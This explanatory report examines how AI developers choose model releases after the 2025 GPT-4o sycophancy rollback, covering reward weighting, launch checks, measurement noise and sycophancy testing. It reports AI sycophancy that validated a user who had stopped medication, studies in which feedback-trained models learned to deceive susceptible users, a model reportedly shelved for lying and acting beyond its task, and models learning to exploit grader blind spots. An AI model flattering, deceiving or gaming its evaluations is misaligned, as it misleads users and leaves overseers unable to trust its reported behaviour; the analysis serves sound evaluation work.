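# How AI developers changed their release process after the 2025 sycophancy and leaderboard incidents

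## How a chatbot update is chosen for release, and what failed in April 2025

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. OpenAI often updates this model. It trains revised versions, tests them and chooses one to release, sometimes under the same name. A trained version that the company is considering for launch is called a release candidate, and the steps from candidate to launch are the release process.

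In late April 2025, OpenAI used that process to release a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised and agreed with users so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI later described in some detail how it trains, tests and approves updates, and promised to change several of the steps.

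### How OpenAI trains an update

OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the fullest public description of how a chatbot update is chosen for release. The company had by then released five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, aimed at personality and helpfulness. To make an update, OpenAI takes a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and puts it through a new round of post-training. This begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or other models. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

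These scores are the reward signals, and OpenAI uses several at once. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals, because training raises the combined score.

An update rarely consists of a single change. Engineers often test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate that model. The combined model can have problems even if each adjustment looked fine alone.

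### The tests before launch

OpenAI tests a finished candidate model with offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts or simulated conversations instead of live users. These evaluations measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company uses the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

Expert testing is less formal. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk at length with the candidate model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and acknowledges that they rely partly on taste. They are meant to catch what automated tests and user trials might miss.

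OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, the only tests it described as blocking, meaning a bad result could stop a launch. These dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For its most advanced models, it checked whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and brought in red teams, testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It had some tests for hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.

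The last step is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the candidate to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. All of these are signals of user approval.

OpenAI's description doesn't explain how the company chooses among several decent candidates. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose in April 2025. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. OpenAI shortlisted the handful that scored highest on offline intelligence and safety evaluations, then tested them on users and picked the winner based on user approval.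 Four employees told the reporters that people in the trial preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and returned to the chatbot on more days.

### The April update, day by day

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better problem-solving and "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o "more proactive", but contains no warning that the model had become more agreeable.

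About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and users noticed the change at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These examples are users' own reports, and people were by then baiting the chatbot for fun. But they match OpenAI's description of the fault, which said the update had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

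On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that recent updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour*. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old sentence had not caused the problem. The new prompt could only be a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), explained that once training has made a model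 sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights, the numerical settings it has learned, and an instruction can't simply switch it off.

The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours. Free users got the older model back first, and Altman said paying users would get it later on Tuesday 29 April.

The rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy but left a milder form of it in the default model for hundreds of millions of people. The restored version, from late March and known internally as GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman's remark had covered. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI knew the version had this problem but kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

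### What OpenAI thinks went wrong in training

OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its 2 May post says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

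A small calculation makes the mechanism concrete. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted sum of two signals:

$$R = w_{\text{main}}\, r_{\text{main}} + w_{\text{thumbs}}\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

OpenAI has published neither its formula nor its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. A user presents a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs-up feedback; a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins, 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights of 0.5, the flattering answer wins, 0.75 to 0.65, even though the candid answer still scores 0.3 higher on the main signal.

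OpenAI called this account an early assessment, and Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent verification. People inside OpenAI told New York Times reporters more bluntly that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That agrees with OpenAI's post, though it probably comes from the same internal inquiry. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, reports that researchers had already trained updates to GPT-4o on user preferences, by showing users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and using their choices. This may help explain why GG was already too agreeable before the April update.

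Research from outside OpenAI partly supports this mechanism. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), published five months before the incident, describes language models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else, so averages across all users could hide the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this behavior can occur, but not how often it occurs in real products.

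People tend to prefer responses that validate them, but the overall margin is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded responses in three datasets of human choices by how far they validated the user. It then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less validating response from the share in which they preferred the more validating one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and 1.5 in a third, which researchers had designed to study diverse values across five countries. Much of the margin came from cases where the user was right and agreement was proper. But when Arena voters had made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, where flattery is especially damaging, the margin rose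 to 23.4 points. In the third dataset, it was slightly negative for the same kind of claim. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT seem more like the Arena votes, since in both cases ordinary users are rating answers to their own questions.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models, on three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that they had after training on preferences. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. If that holds for larger models, most sycophancy does not come from user feedback. OpenAI's diagnosis of its own update could still be right, because OpenAI was explaining a jump between two versions. Yang and colleagues studied where the ordinary level of sycophancy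 arises, and none of their models had a training signal from live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings added. The two accounts are also compatible, since a primary signal can hold sycophancy in check only if the tendency is already there, and if a model leans towards flattery after fine-tuning, little extra reward for flattery could make it more sycophantic.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) amplifies sycophancy through the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or the interaction between the two.

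### The decision to launch

HH reached the public through a flawed release decision as well as bad training. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those on behaviour, and the A/B test seemed to show that the users who tried the model liked it. But some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI framed the decision as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and in its post of 2 May described this as "the wrong call".

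The sources disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate the user. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never reached the formal record of the tests. If the newspaper's account is right, people at the company had identified the problem before the launch, but OpenAI gave their judgement less weight than the numbers.

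The A/B test could hardly have settled whether to release the update, because OpenAI judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had partly trained the model on. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well on the test.

### What OpenAI promised to change

The post of 2 May lists six changes to the process:

1. **Approval of behaviour:** OpenAI will formally treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, on proxy measurements or qualitative signals if need be, even when A/B results look good.
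2. **Opt-in testing:** "in some cases" it plans to add an "alpha" phase, a trial before launch with users who have volunteered to give feedback.
3. **Expert testing:** spot checks and interactive testing should count for more in the final decision.
4. **Offline evaluations and A/B tests:** it is working to improve both quickly, with no details given.
5. **Model Spec:** it is working on better evaluations of whether models follow its principles of behaviour.
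6. **Communication:** it will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI added that it was building sycophancy evaluations into the deployment process. The firmest commitment is the first, which makes behaviour problems launch-blocking, meaning that one such problem is enough to stop a release whatever the other results.

None of the six concerns the reward signals, although OpenAI had just traced the fault to them. In its statement of 29 April, the company had, however, promised to refine its core training techniques and to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would change the goal of training, though long-term satisfaction is still a kind of user approval.

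User approval had also caused trouble elsewhere that month. Meta entered an unreleased variant of its Llama 4 model on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Both episodes led to announcements of reform. A reform can change the selection criterion, which is the quantity a developer tries to maximise when it trains models or chooses among candidates. Or it can add a check, a pass-or-fail condition that may reject a candidate but does not rank the ones that pass. OpenAI chose HH because users liked it best. Did the reforms change what developers select for, or do developers still use the same criterion with more checks?

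## How to tell a changed selection criterion from an added check

OpenAI could keep all six of its promises and still choose the model that users like best. Whether a reform changes that choice depends on which of four parts of the process it alters.

A developer can change the reward signals used in training by adding one, dropping one or shifting their weights. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 when it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. A developer can also change how it ranks the finished candidates, say by deducting points for flattery. It can add a check, such as a limit on how often a candidate flatters. Or it can change only what it discloses, for example by publishing a test result or a fuller release note for a model it would have launched anyway.

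New reward signals and ranking rules change the selection criterion, but checks and disclosures do not. Embarrassment over a published number may still lead a company to change more the next time.

Some of OpenAI's list is easy to sort. Treating behaviour problems as launch-blocking is a check, and announcing subtle updates is disclosure. The new evaluations and the alpha phase are harder to place because their effect depends on how the developer responds to a bad result. A developer can include the same sycophancy score in the reward, use it to rank candidates, block a launch over it, or only report it in a system card, the document published with a model to report its safety tests. Giving expert testers more weight is also ambiguous. It is a check if they can veto a launch, but it changes the ranking if the developer counts their opinion alongside the A/B result.

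Software companies combined an objective with checks well before chatbots. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes one such rule, under which a company ships a change if at least one success metric is significantly better and every "guardrail" metric is significantly non-inferior, meaning the test has ruled out a loss larger than an agreed margin. A guardrail like this compares the candidate with the current product, so it offers little protection against a fault the current product already has, like the milder sycophancy in GG, the version OpenAI went back to. Small permitted losses can also add up, so if each update may be one point worse than the last, five updates may leave the product five points worse.

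### Five candidates and several ways to choose

Suppose a developer has trained five candidate models and knows each one's win rate and sycophancy rate. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which users prefer the candidate's answer to the current model's. The sycophancy rate is the share of test prompts on which the candidate flatters the user or wrongly agrees. All the numbers in this example are invented.

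| Candidate | Win rate (%) | Sycophancy rate (%) | Win rate minus sycophancy | Win rate minus twice sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 14 | 44 | 30 |
| B | 56 | 9 | 47 | 38 |
| C | 55 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| D | 52 | 3 | 49 | 46 |
| E | 49 | 2 | 47 | 45 |

If the developer selects on approval alone, A wins. This is roughly how OpenAI picked HH from its shortlist. If the developer adds a check that rejects any candidate above 15% sycophancy, A passes and still wins. With a 10% limit, A fails and B wins. With a 6% limit, C wins.

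So a check changes which model ships only when it rejects the one the developer would otherwise have released. A developer with the 15% limit could truthfully announce that every model it ships has passed a sycophancy check, even though it would have shipped the same models without one.

The winners also end up close to the limit. B has a rate of 9% under a limit of 10%, and C has 5% under a limit of 6%. Where flattery wins votes, the most popular candidate that passes will tend to have a rate near the limit. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a simple mathematical example, which is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$. Lowering the cosine always raises the sine, so the best permitted answer is exactly at the limit, where $\sin x = \epsilon$.

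xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, provides a real case that looks like this. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August of that year, made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a set of questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when under pressure to lie. In November the company released Grok 4.1. According to the announcement, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), users preferred it to the previous model in 64.78% of blind comparisons during a two-week trial on live traffic, and it took first place on Arena. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 49% when the model reasons before answering and 46% when it doesn't, up from 43% for Grok 4. The sycophancy rate rose from 7% to 19% and 23% in the same two modes, and the framework set no limit on sycophancy at all. One release is thin evidence for a pattern, and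 xAI may have had other reasons for choosing this version, but a popular model just inside the one limit and well up on the measure without a limit is what approval plus a check would produce.

The developer could instead change the ranking rule. Subtracting the sycophancy rate from the win rate selects C, while subtracting it twice selects D, which users like noticeably less. The subtraction affects every candidate's score, however low its sycophancy rate, whereas a check has no effect below its limit. For example, suppose a sixth candidate has a win rate of 55.5% and a sycophancy rate of 5.9%. Under the 6% check, it would replace C because its win rate is half a point higher. Under the single subtraction, it would score 49.6, and C would still be selected.

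An added check can be a stronger reform than a changed criterion. A candidate with a win rate of 75% and a sycophancy rate of 20% scores 55 after the single subtraction, more than any candidate in the table, but it would fail any of the three checks.

The two methods can also lead to different choices. If the developer multiplies the sycophancy rate by a weight before subtracting it, A scores highest when the weight is below one third, C when it is between one third and 1.5, D when it is between 1.5 and 3, and E when it is above 3. No weight makes B score highest, because B lies slightly inside the straight line that joins A and C on a graph of the two rates. With a 10% limit, the developer would choose B. Ramirez and colleagues make the general point that a well-chosen penalty can replace a limit when the problem is convex (roughly, when the trade-off curve has no dents of this sort), but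 that training a neural network rarely is.

They also make an argument about accountability, which matters more for anyone judging a company from outside. A stated limit is a claim about the model that is either true or false, whereas "We penalise sycophancy in training" doesn't specify how sycophantic the model ends up. Raising a stated limit is also visible. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement too, but it can pass for routine tuning.

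### What noisy measurements do to a check

So far the developer has known the true rates. In practice it estimates them from a limited number of prompts. Take a candidate whose true sycophancy rate is 12%, which should fail a 10% limit, and test it on 200 prompts. On average it will be sycophantic on 24 of them, but it passes if luck brings the number down to 20 or fewer. If each prompt is an independent draw, the chance of that is

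$$P(X \le 20) = \sum_{k=0}^{20} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.12^{k}\, 0.88^{200-k} \approx 0.23,$$

or a little more than one time in five. If the developer tests ten such candidates independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.77^{10}$, which is more than nine in ten.

This problem gets worse because the developer then picks the most popular candidate that passed. A candidate with a true rate of 12% falls between A and B. If its popularity does too, the developer will choose it over B whenever it passes by luck. Using 2,000 prompts instead of 200 cuts that candidate's chance of passing to only about 3 in 1,000. Testing all ten candidates on the same prompts also lowers the chance that one passes by luck, because they then share some of their luck, good or bad.

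xAI's margin was thinner than the one in this example. MASK has 1,000 questions, and near one half the standard error on 1,000 questions is about 1.6 percentage points, so a measured 49% can't establish that the true rate is below 50%.

The same kind of luck inflates the approval score. If a developer measures several candidates and picks the one with the highest score, that candidate is probably good, but measurement errors probably also raised its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes how it arises in ordinary A/B testing, where companies use the same experiment to decide whether to launch a change and to estimate its benefit, and can declare changes "winners" that do little or nothing.

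A formula gives the size of the effect. Let the true scores of $K$ candidates vary with standard deviation $s$, let each measurement add an independent error with standard deviation $e$, and assume that both follow a normal distribution. On average the best measured score then exceeds the mean of the group by

$$\kappa_K \sqrt{s^2 + e^2},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only the fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of that lead is real. If $s$ and $e$ are both one percentage point, the best of four appears to lead by about 1.5 points and the best of sixteen by 2.5, and half of each lead is luck. Trying more candidates does find better ones, but it also widens the gap between the score and the truth. This bears on leaderboards too, where a developer may test many private variants and publish only the best result.

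Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much a test score overstates accuracy when the same test is used for selection. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, producing four versions at a time. The program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small test set, then repeated the process with the same test set. The researchers also scored the results on 600 separate questions not used for selection. With 16 items in the test set, the final test score exceeded accuracy on the 600 questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying banking queries and school mathematics. None involved flattery, but the same arithmetic applies whatever the test measures.

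Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a winner, and none reliably gave a better final result than keeping whatever scored higher. On one task, using a conventional significance test lost most of the available improvement, 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the program had never used for selection did make the reported gain more accurate, cutting its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

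The equivalent for a sycophancy check is to retest the chosen candidate on new prompts. In the example with ten candidates, a second test on 200 new prompts lowers the chance of launching a candidate that should have failed from 92% to about 21%. That holds only if the developer stops when the chosen candidate fails the retest. If the developer moves on to the next candidate that passed the first test, the chance rises again.

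Noise of this kind probably had little to do with what went wrong in April 2025, since a larger A/B test would most likely have confirmed that users preferred HH. Better measurement helps when noise leads a developer to choose the wrong model, but not when the developer measures approval accurately and approval is the wrong thing to maximise.

### When a check changes what teams build

The line between criterion and check is less sharp than the example suggests, because a strict check that engineers know about in advance and run often also changes the candidates. In the example, the five candidates are fixed before the check is applied. In practice, engineers who know about a 6% limit will run the sycophancy test during development, abandon recipes that do badly on it, and add training examples or reward signals that lower the rate.

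A selection criterion and a check can merge completely, as they do in a training method that Ramirez and colleagues recommend for non-negotiable requirements. The developer sets a limit, and during training the program raises the penalty weight while the model breaks the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. The model trains against a penalty, just as it would with an extra reward signal, but the limit determines how large the penalty is. In one experiment, they required a classifier to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalty weights they tried came within one percentage point of the target, though a finer search might have found one that did. The adjusting method hit the target at 15 of 20 settings, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target.

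Management theorists noticed decades ago that goals and constraints overlap. Eilon's *Goals and Constraints in Decision-making* lists converting goals into constraints as one way to optimise, alongside trading the goals off against one another.

An added check differs from a changed selection criterion in degree, depending on how early developers run the check and how often it rejects something they wanted to ship. A check that engineers run every week on every experiment has much of the effect of a new criterion, while one they run only once, just before launch, and that has never stopped anything has almost none.

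Two differences remain even then. First, once a candidate is safely below the limit, teams have no reason to reduce sycophancy further under a check, but they still do under a penalty. Second, teams can train for a test they know in advance. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can meet a requirement on its training data and break it on new data (penalties have the same problem). A falling score on a familiar test may therefore mean that the model flatters people less, or only that it has learned to behave on that kind of prompt.

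### Evidence that outsiders can look for

Companies rarely publish their candidates or say how they ranked them, so outsiders have to work from traces.

The most persuasive evidence that a check works is that it rejected a popular candidate. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at working without human help. OpenAI gave up a model it wanted, which the 15% check in the example never forces a developer to do. But the reported faults were deception and acting beyond the assigned task, not flattery, and neither article gives a win rate, so the case doesn't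 show whether OpenAI would reject a model for pleasing users too much.

A published threshold is weaker evidence, because a company can set it loosely or explain away a failure. xAI published a limit on dishonesty of 1 in 2, which is generous. The model card for its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, said that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people were likely to use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the framework made no exception for a model's intended use. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published in December, still included the threshold. The June 2026 version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), no longer states it and says that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Outsiders could object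 to how xAI treated the coding model, and can see that the limit was removed, only because xAI had published a number.

A new term in the reward is evidence of a changed criterion if the developer says what the term does. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is fairly specific about this. During training, a language model judges how severe any undesirable behaviour is, and the response loses reward accordingly. Compared with Grok 4, the share of answers that changed to match a user's misleading hint fell from 7% to 4%. On a second test, which compares the model's answers to users with opposite beliefs, the rate barely moved, from 36% to 35%. Because the card doesn't give the weight on the new term, outsiders can't tell whether it was too small or whether the training taught the model to avoid only one form of sycophancy. The Grok 4.1 card shows why such statements shouldn't be taken on trust.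 It reports that training had reduced sycophancy, but the table beside that claim gives a rate roughly three times that of Grok 4.

A changed ranking rule is the hardest to detect because it affects only the choice between candidates that have all passed the checks. A developer might describe the rule. If it doesn't, a launch that can't be explained by user approval plus a check would suggest that the rule has changed. With a 6% limit on sycophancy, C, D and E all pass, and a developer that still ranks by approval will launch C. If it launches D and the other results are equal, it is no longer choosing the model that users like best.

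## Testing for sycophancy before release

Limiting or penalizing sycophancy requires a way to measure it, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no test that did so. The company published its first sycophancy scores that August with GPT-5, the model family that succeeded GPT-4o. It had also used a similar score to train GPT-5, which probably mattered more than the test.

### How to build such a test

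The developer starts by collecting prompts, which should resemble what people type, because a model can behave well on a tidy textbook question and badly in the middle of a long, upset conversation. But a random sample of traffic wastes most of the effort, because requests such as turning notes into a table give the model little chance to flatter anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a compromise, a fixed set of messages that "resemble production traffic and could elicit a bad response". A score on these messages doesn't measure how often users meet the fault, since the developer picked them for being difficult.

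Testers next need a definition of sycophancy that a grader can apply. They have to decide whether opening with "Great question" or praising a good poem counts. Agreeing with a user who is right shouldn't count. OpenAI hasn't published the definition it used for GPT-5.

The grader is usually another language model, which reads the conversation and the definition and returns a score, because people would be too slow to read thousands of answers from every candidate. The grader makes mistakes, so somebody has to check it. For a different test in the same card, on factual errors, OpenAI had people judge the same claims as its grading model, and the two agreed 75% of the time. When staff looked at the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. The card contains no such comparison for sycophancy, which is surely harder to judge because nobody can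 look up how much praise a poem deserves.

The effect of grading mistakes is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the true share of sycophantic answers, $t$ the fraction of them that the grader catches, and $f$ the fraction of good answers that it wrongly flags. The measured share is then

$$m = t\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

In a hypothetical example, a grader catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the true rate falls from 12% to 3%, the measured rate falls from 15.2% to about 7.6%, so a three-quarters reduction looks like a reduction of about half.

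That error at least makes the developer look worse than it is. A grader that catches one model's flattery better than another's is more dangerous. If it mainly detects gushing adjectives, it will miss a model that dryly agrees with everything, and the comparison will favour the wrong model.

Finally, the developer averages the scores and compares the result with the current model's average on the same prompts, using the same grader. A score of 0.05 means very little without this comparison.

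### Flattery, giving way and harmful plans

People use "sycophancy" for several faults, and a test for one can miss the others. Suppose a user pastes in a weak business plan for a bakery. Flattery here means praise the plan doesn't deserve, so the test needs a standard for how much praise it deserves. One way to get that standard is to submit the plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and measure how much more favorable the feedback is when the plan is presented as the user's.

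To test whether a model gives way on facts, the developer needs questions with known answers. For example, a user claims that sales growing 10% a year will double in five years, and the model correctly answers that it takes a little over seven. The user replies, "No, I'm sure it's five," without giving a reason, and the model apologises and agrees. The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons under pressure, so it doesn't depend on a grader's taste. The test also needs a second half in which the user is right and the model is wrong, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

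Later the user mentions that they have stopped taking their heart tablets to save money for the deposit. To judge the reply, the grader needs a description of the harm and of what a good reply would do about it, because comparing two versions of the plan or using an answer key doesn't help here. The prompts may also have to be long, since people often mention such things in passing after an hour of talking about something else.

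A model can do well on two of these and fail the other. The worst of the replies, which explains how other people have managed without their medication, contains no flattery and may contain no factual error. xAI's two tests of Grok 4.20 showed a milder split, with progress on one and almost none on the other.

A single sycophancy score depends on the mix of prompts used in the test. A developer that tests mostly for flattery can report a large improvement while its model still gives in to users who are wrong about arithmetic. OpenAI published one score per model for GPT-5, with no breakdown by type of sycophancy.

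### The GPT-5 scores

The OpenAI card covers two main models: gpt-5-main, which is fast and answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Offline score | Sycophancy in early A/B tests, relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | baseline |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
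| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | no figure |

The offline sycophancy score was 64% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 72% lower for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error, so the effect of chance can only be estimated roughly. The estimate here assumes that each score is the share of answers the grader marked as sycophantic (the card doesn't specify the scale) and that each model answered a separate set of prompts. With only 200 prompts per model, the gap between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main would still be more than three standard errors, so that improvement is very unlikely to be noise. The gap between the two GPT-5 models is much smaller, and would reach two standard errors only with about 2,400 prompts per model.

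In April, OpenAI had used its A/B test to find out whether people liked the new model. This time it also took a random sample of answers from the trial and measured how many were sycophantic. The same trial can therefore measure both approval and sycophancy, which is one dishonest way to win approval, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

OpenAI called the A/B measurement preliminary and gave only relative changes. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%, and users would have very different experiences in the two cases. Still, it's reassuring that live traffic and prepared prompts showed falls of similar size.

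OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest version of GPT-4o rather than with HH, the update it had withdrawn in April. A good way to validate a sycophancy test would be to run it on both HH and GG, the version OpenAI restored. Users noticed the difference between those two within days, so a test that scored them the same would be no use. If OpenAI made this comparison, it left the result out of the card.

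### When the test score is also a reward

For GPT-5, OpenAI took conversations representative of real traffic, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 system card that changes in post-training have more effect than a new system prompt, which it had used as a stopgap in April.

This reform changes the selection criterion, at least in training. In the earlier example of a user with a weak business plan, the flattering answer beat the candid one by 0.75 to 0.65 when the two reward signals had equal weights. Now give each answer a sycophancy score $s$, say 0.60 for the flattering one and 0.05 for the candid one, and subtract it with weight $w$:

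$$R' = R - w\,s$$

The candid answer earns the higher reward only when $0.65 - 0.05w$ exceeds $0.75 - 0.60w$, which requires a weight $w$ above about 0.18. The large fall in the scores suggests that OpenAI's weight was big enough to matter, although other changes between GPT-4o and GPT-5 may have contributed.

Training on the score makes the test harder to trust, because the developer is then testing the model on something close to what it was trained on. This can go wrong in two ways, and the published results help with only one.

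The model may have learned to avoid sycophancy only on a particular kind of prompt. OpenAI meant both the training conversations and the test messages to resemble real traffic, and it doesn't specify in the card how separate it kept them. The A/B result is decent evidence against this, since people in the trial wrote their own messages.

The model may instead have learned what the grader misses, since reinforcement learning is very good at finding such gaps. If the grader penalizes compliments but not quiet agreement, training will remove the compliments, which lower the reward, and keep the agreement, which still raises it through the signals for user approval. If the same grader also scored the training answers, the offline test and the live sample, all three scores would improve while users went on hearing what they wanted to hear. The A/B result would not reveal the problem. A second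 assessment would help, either from human readers or from a different grading model with a differently worded definition of sycophancy.

OpenAI's later system cards show how little a score can mean when the test is close to the training data. The example is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page to hijack a model that reads it. OpenAI acknowledged in both its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that its prompt injection tests were splits of its training data and so couldn't show how the models would handle new attacks. On the test with attacks inside function calls (requests that the model sends to other software), GPT-5.1 Thinking scored a perfect 1.000 and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.978. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave results for a new version of the test,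 which also covered web search and used largely the same format but stronger attacks. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.423 on this version and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.697.

Stronger attacks would have lowered the scores anyway, so familiarity with the old test may not explain the whole drop. But the models' ranking also reversed, so anyone who had relied on the old test to choose between these two would have picked the weaker one.

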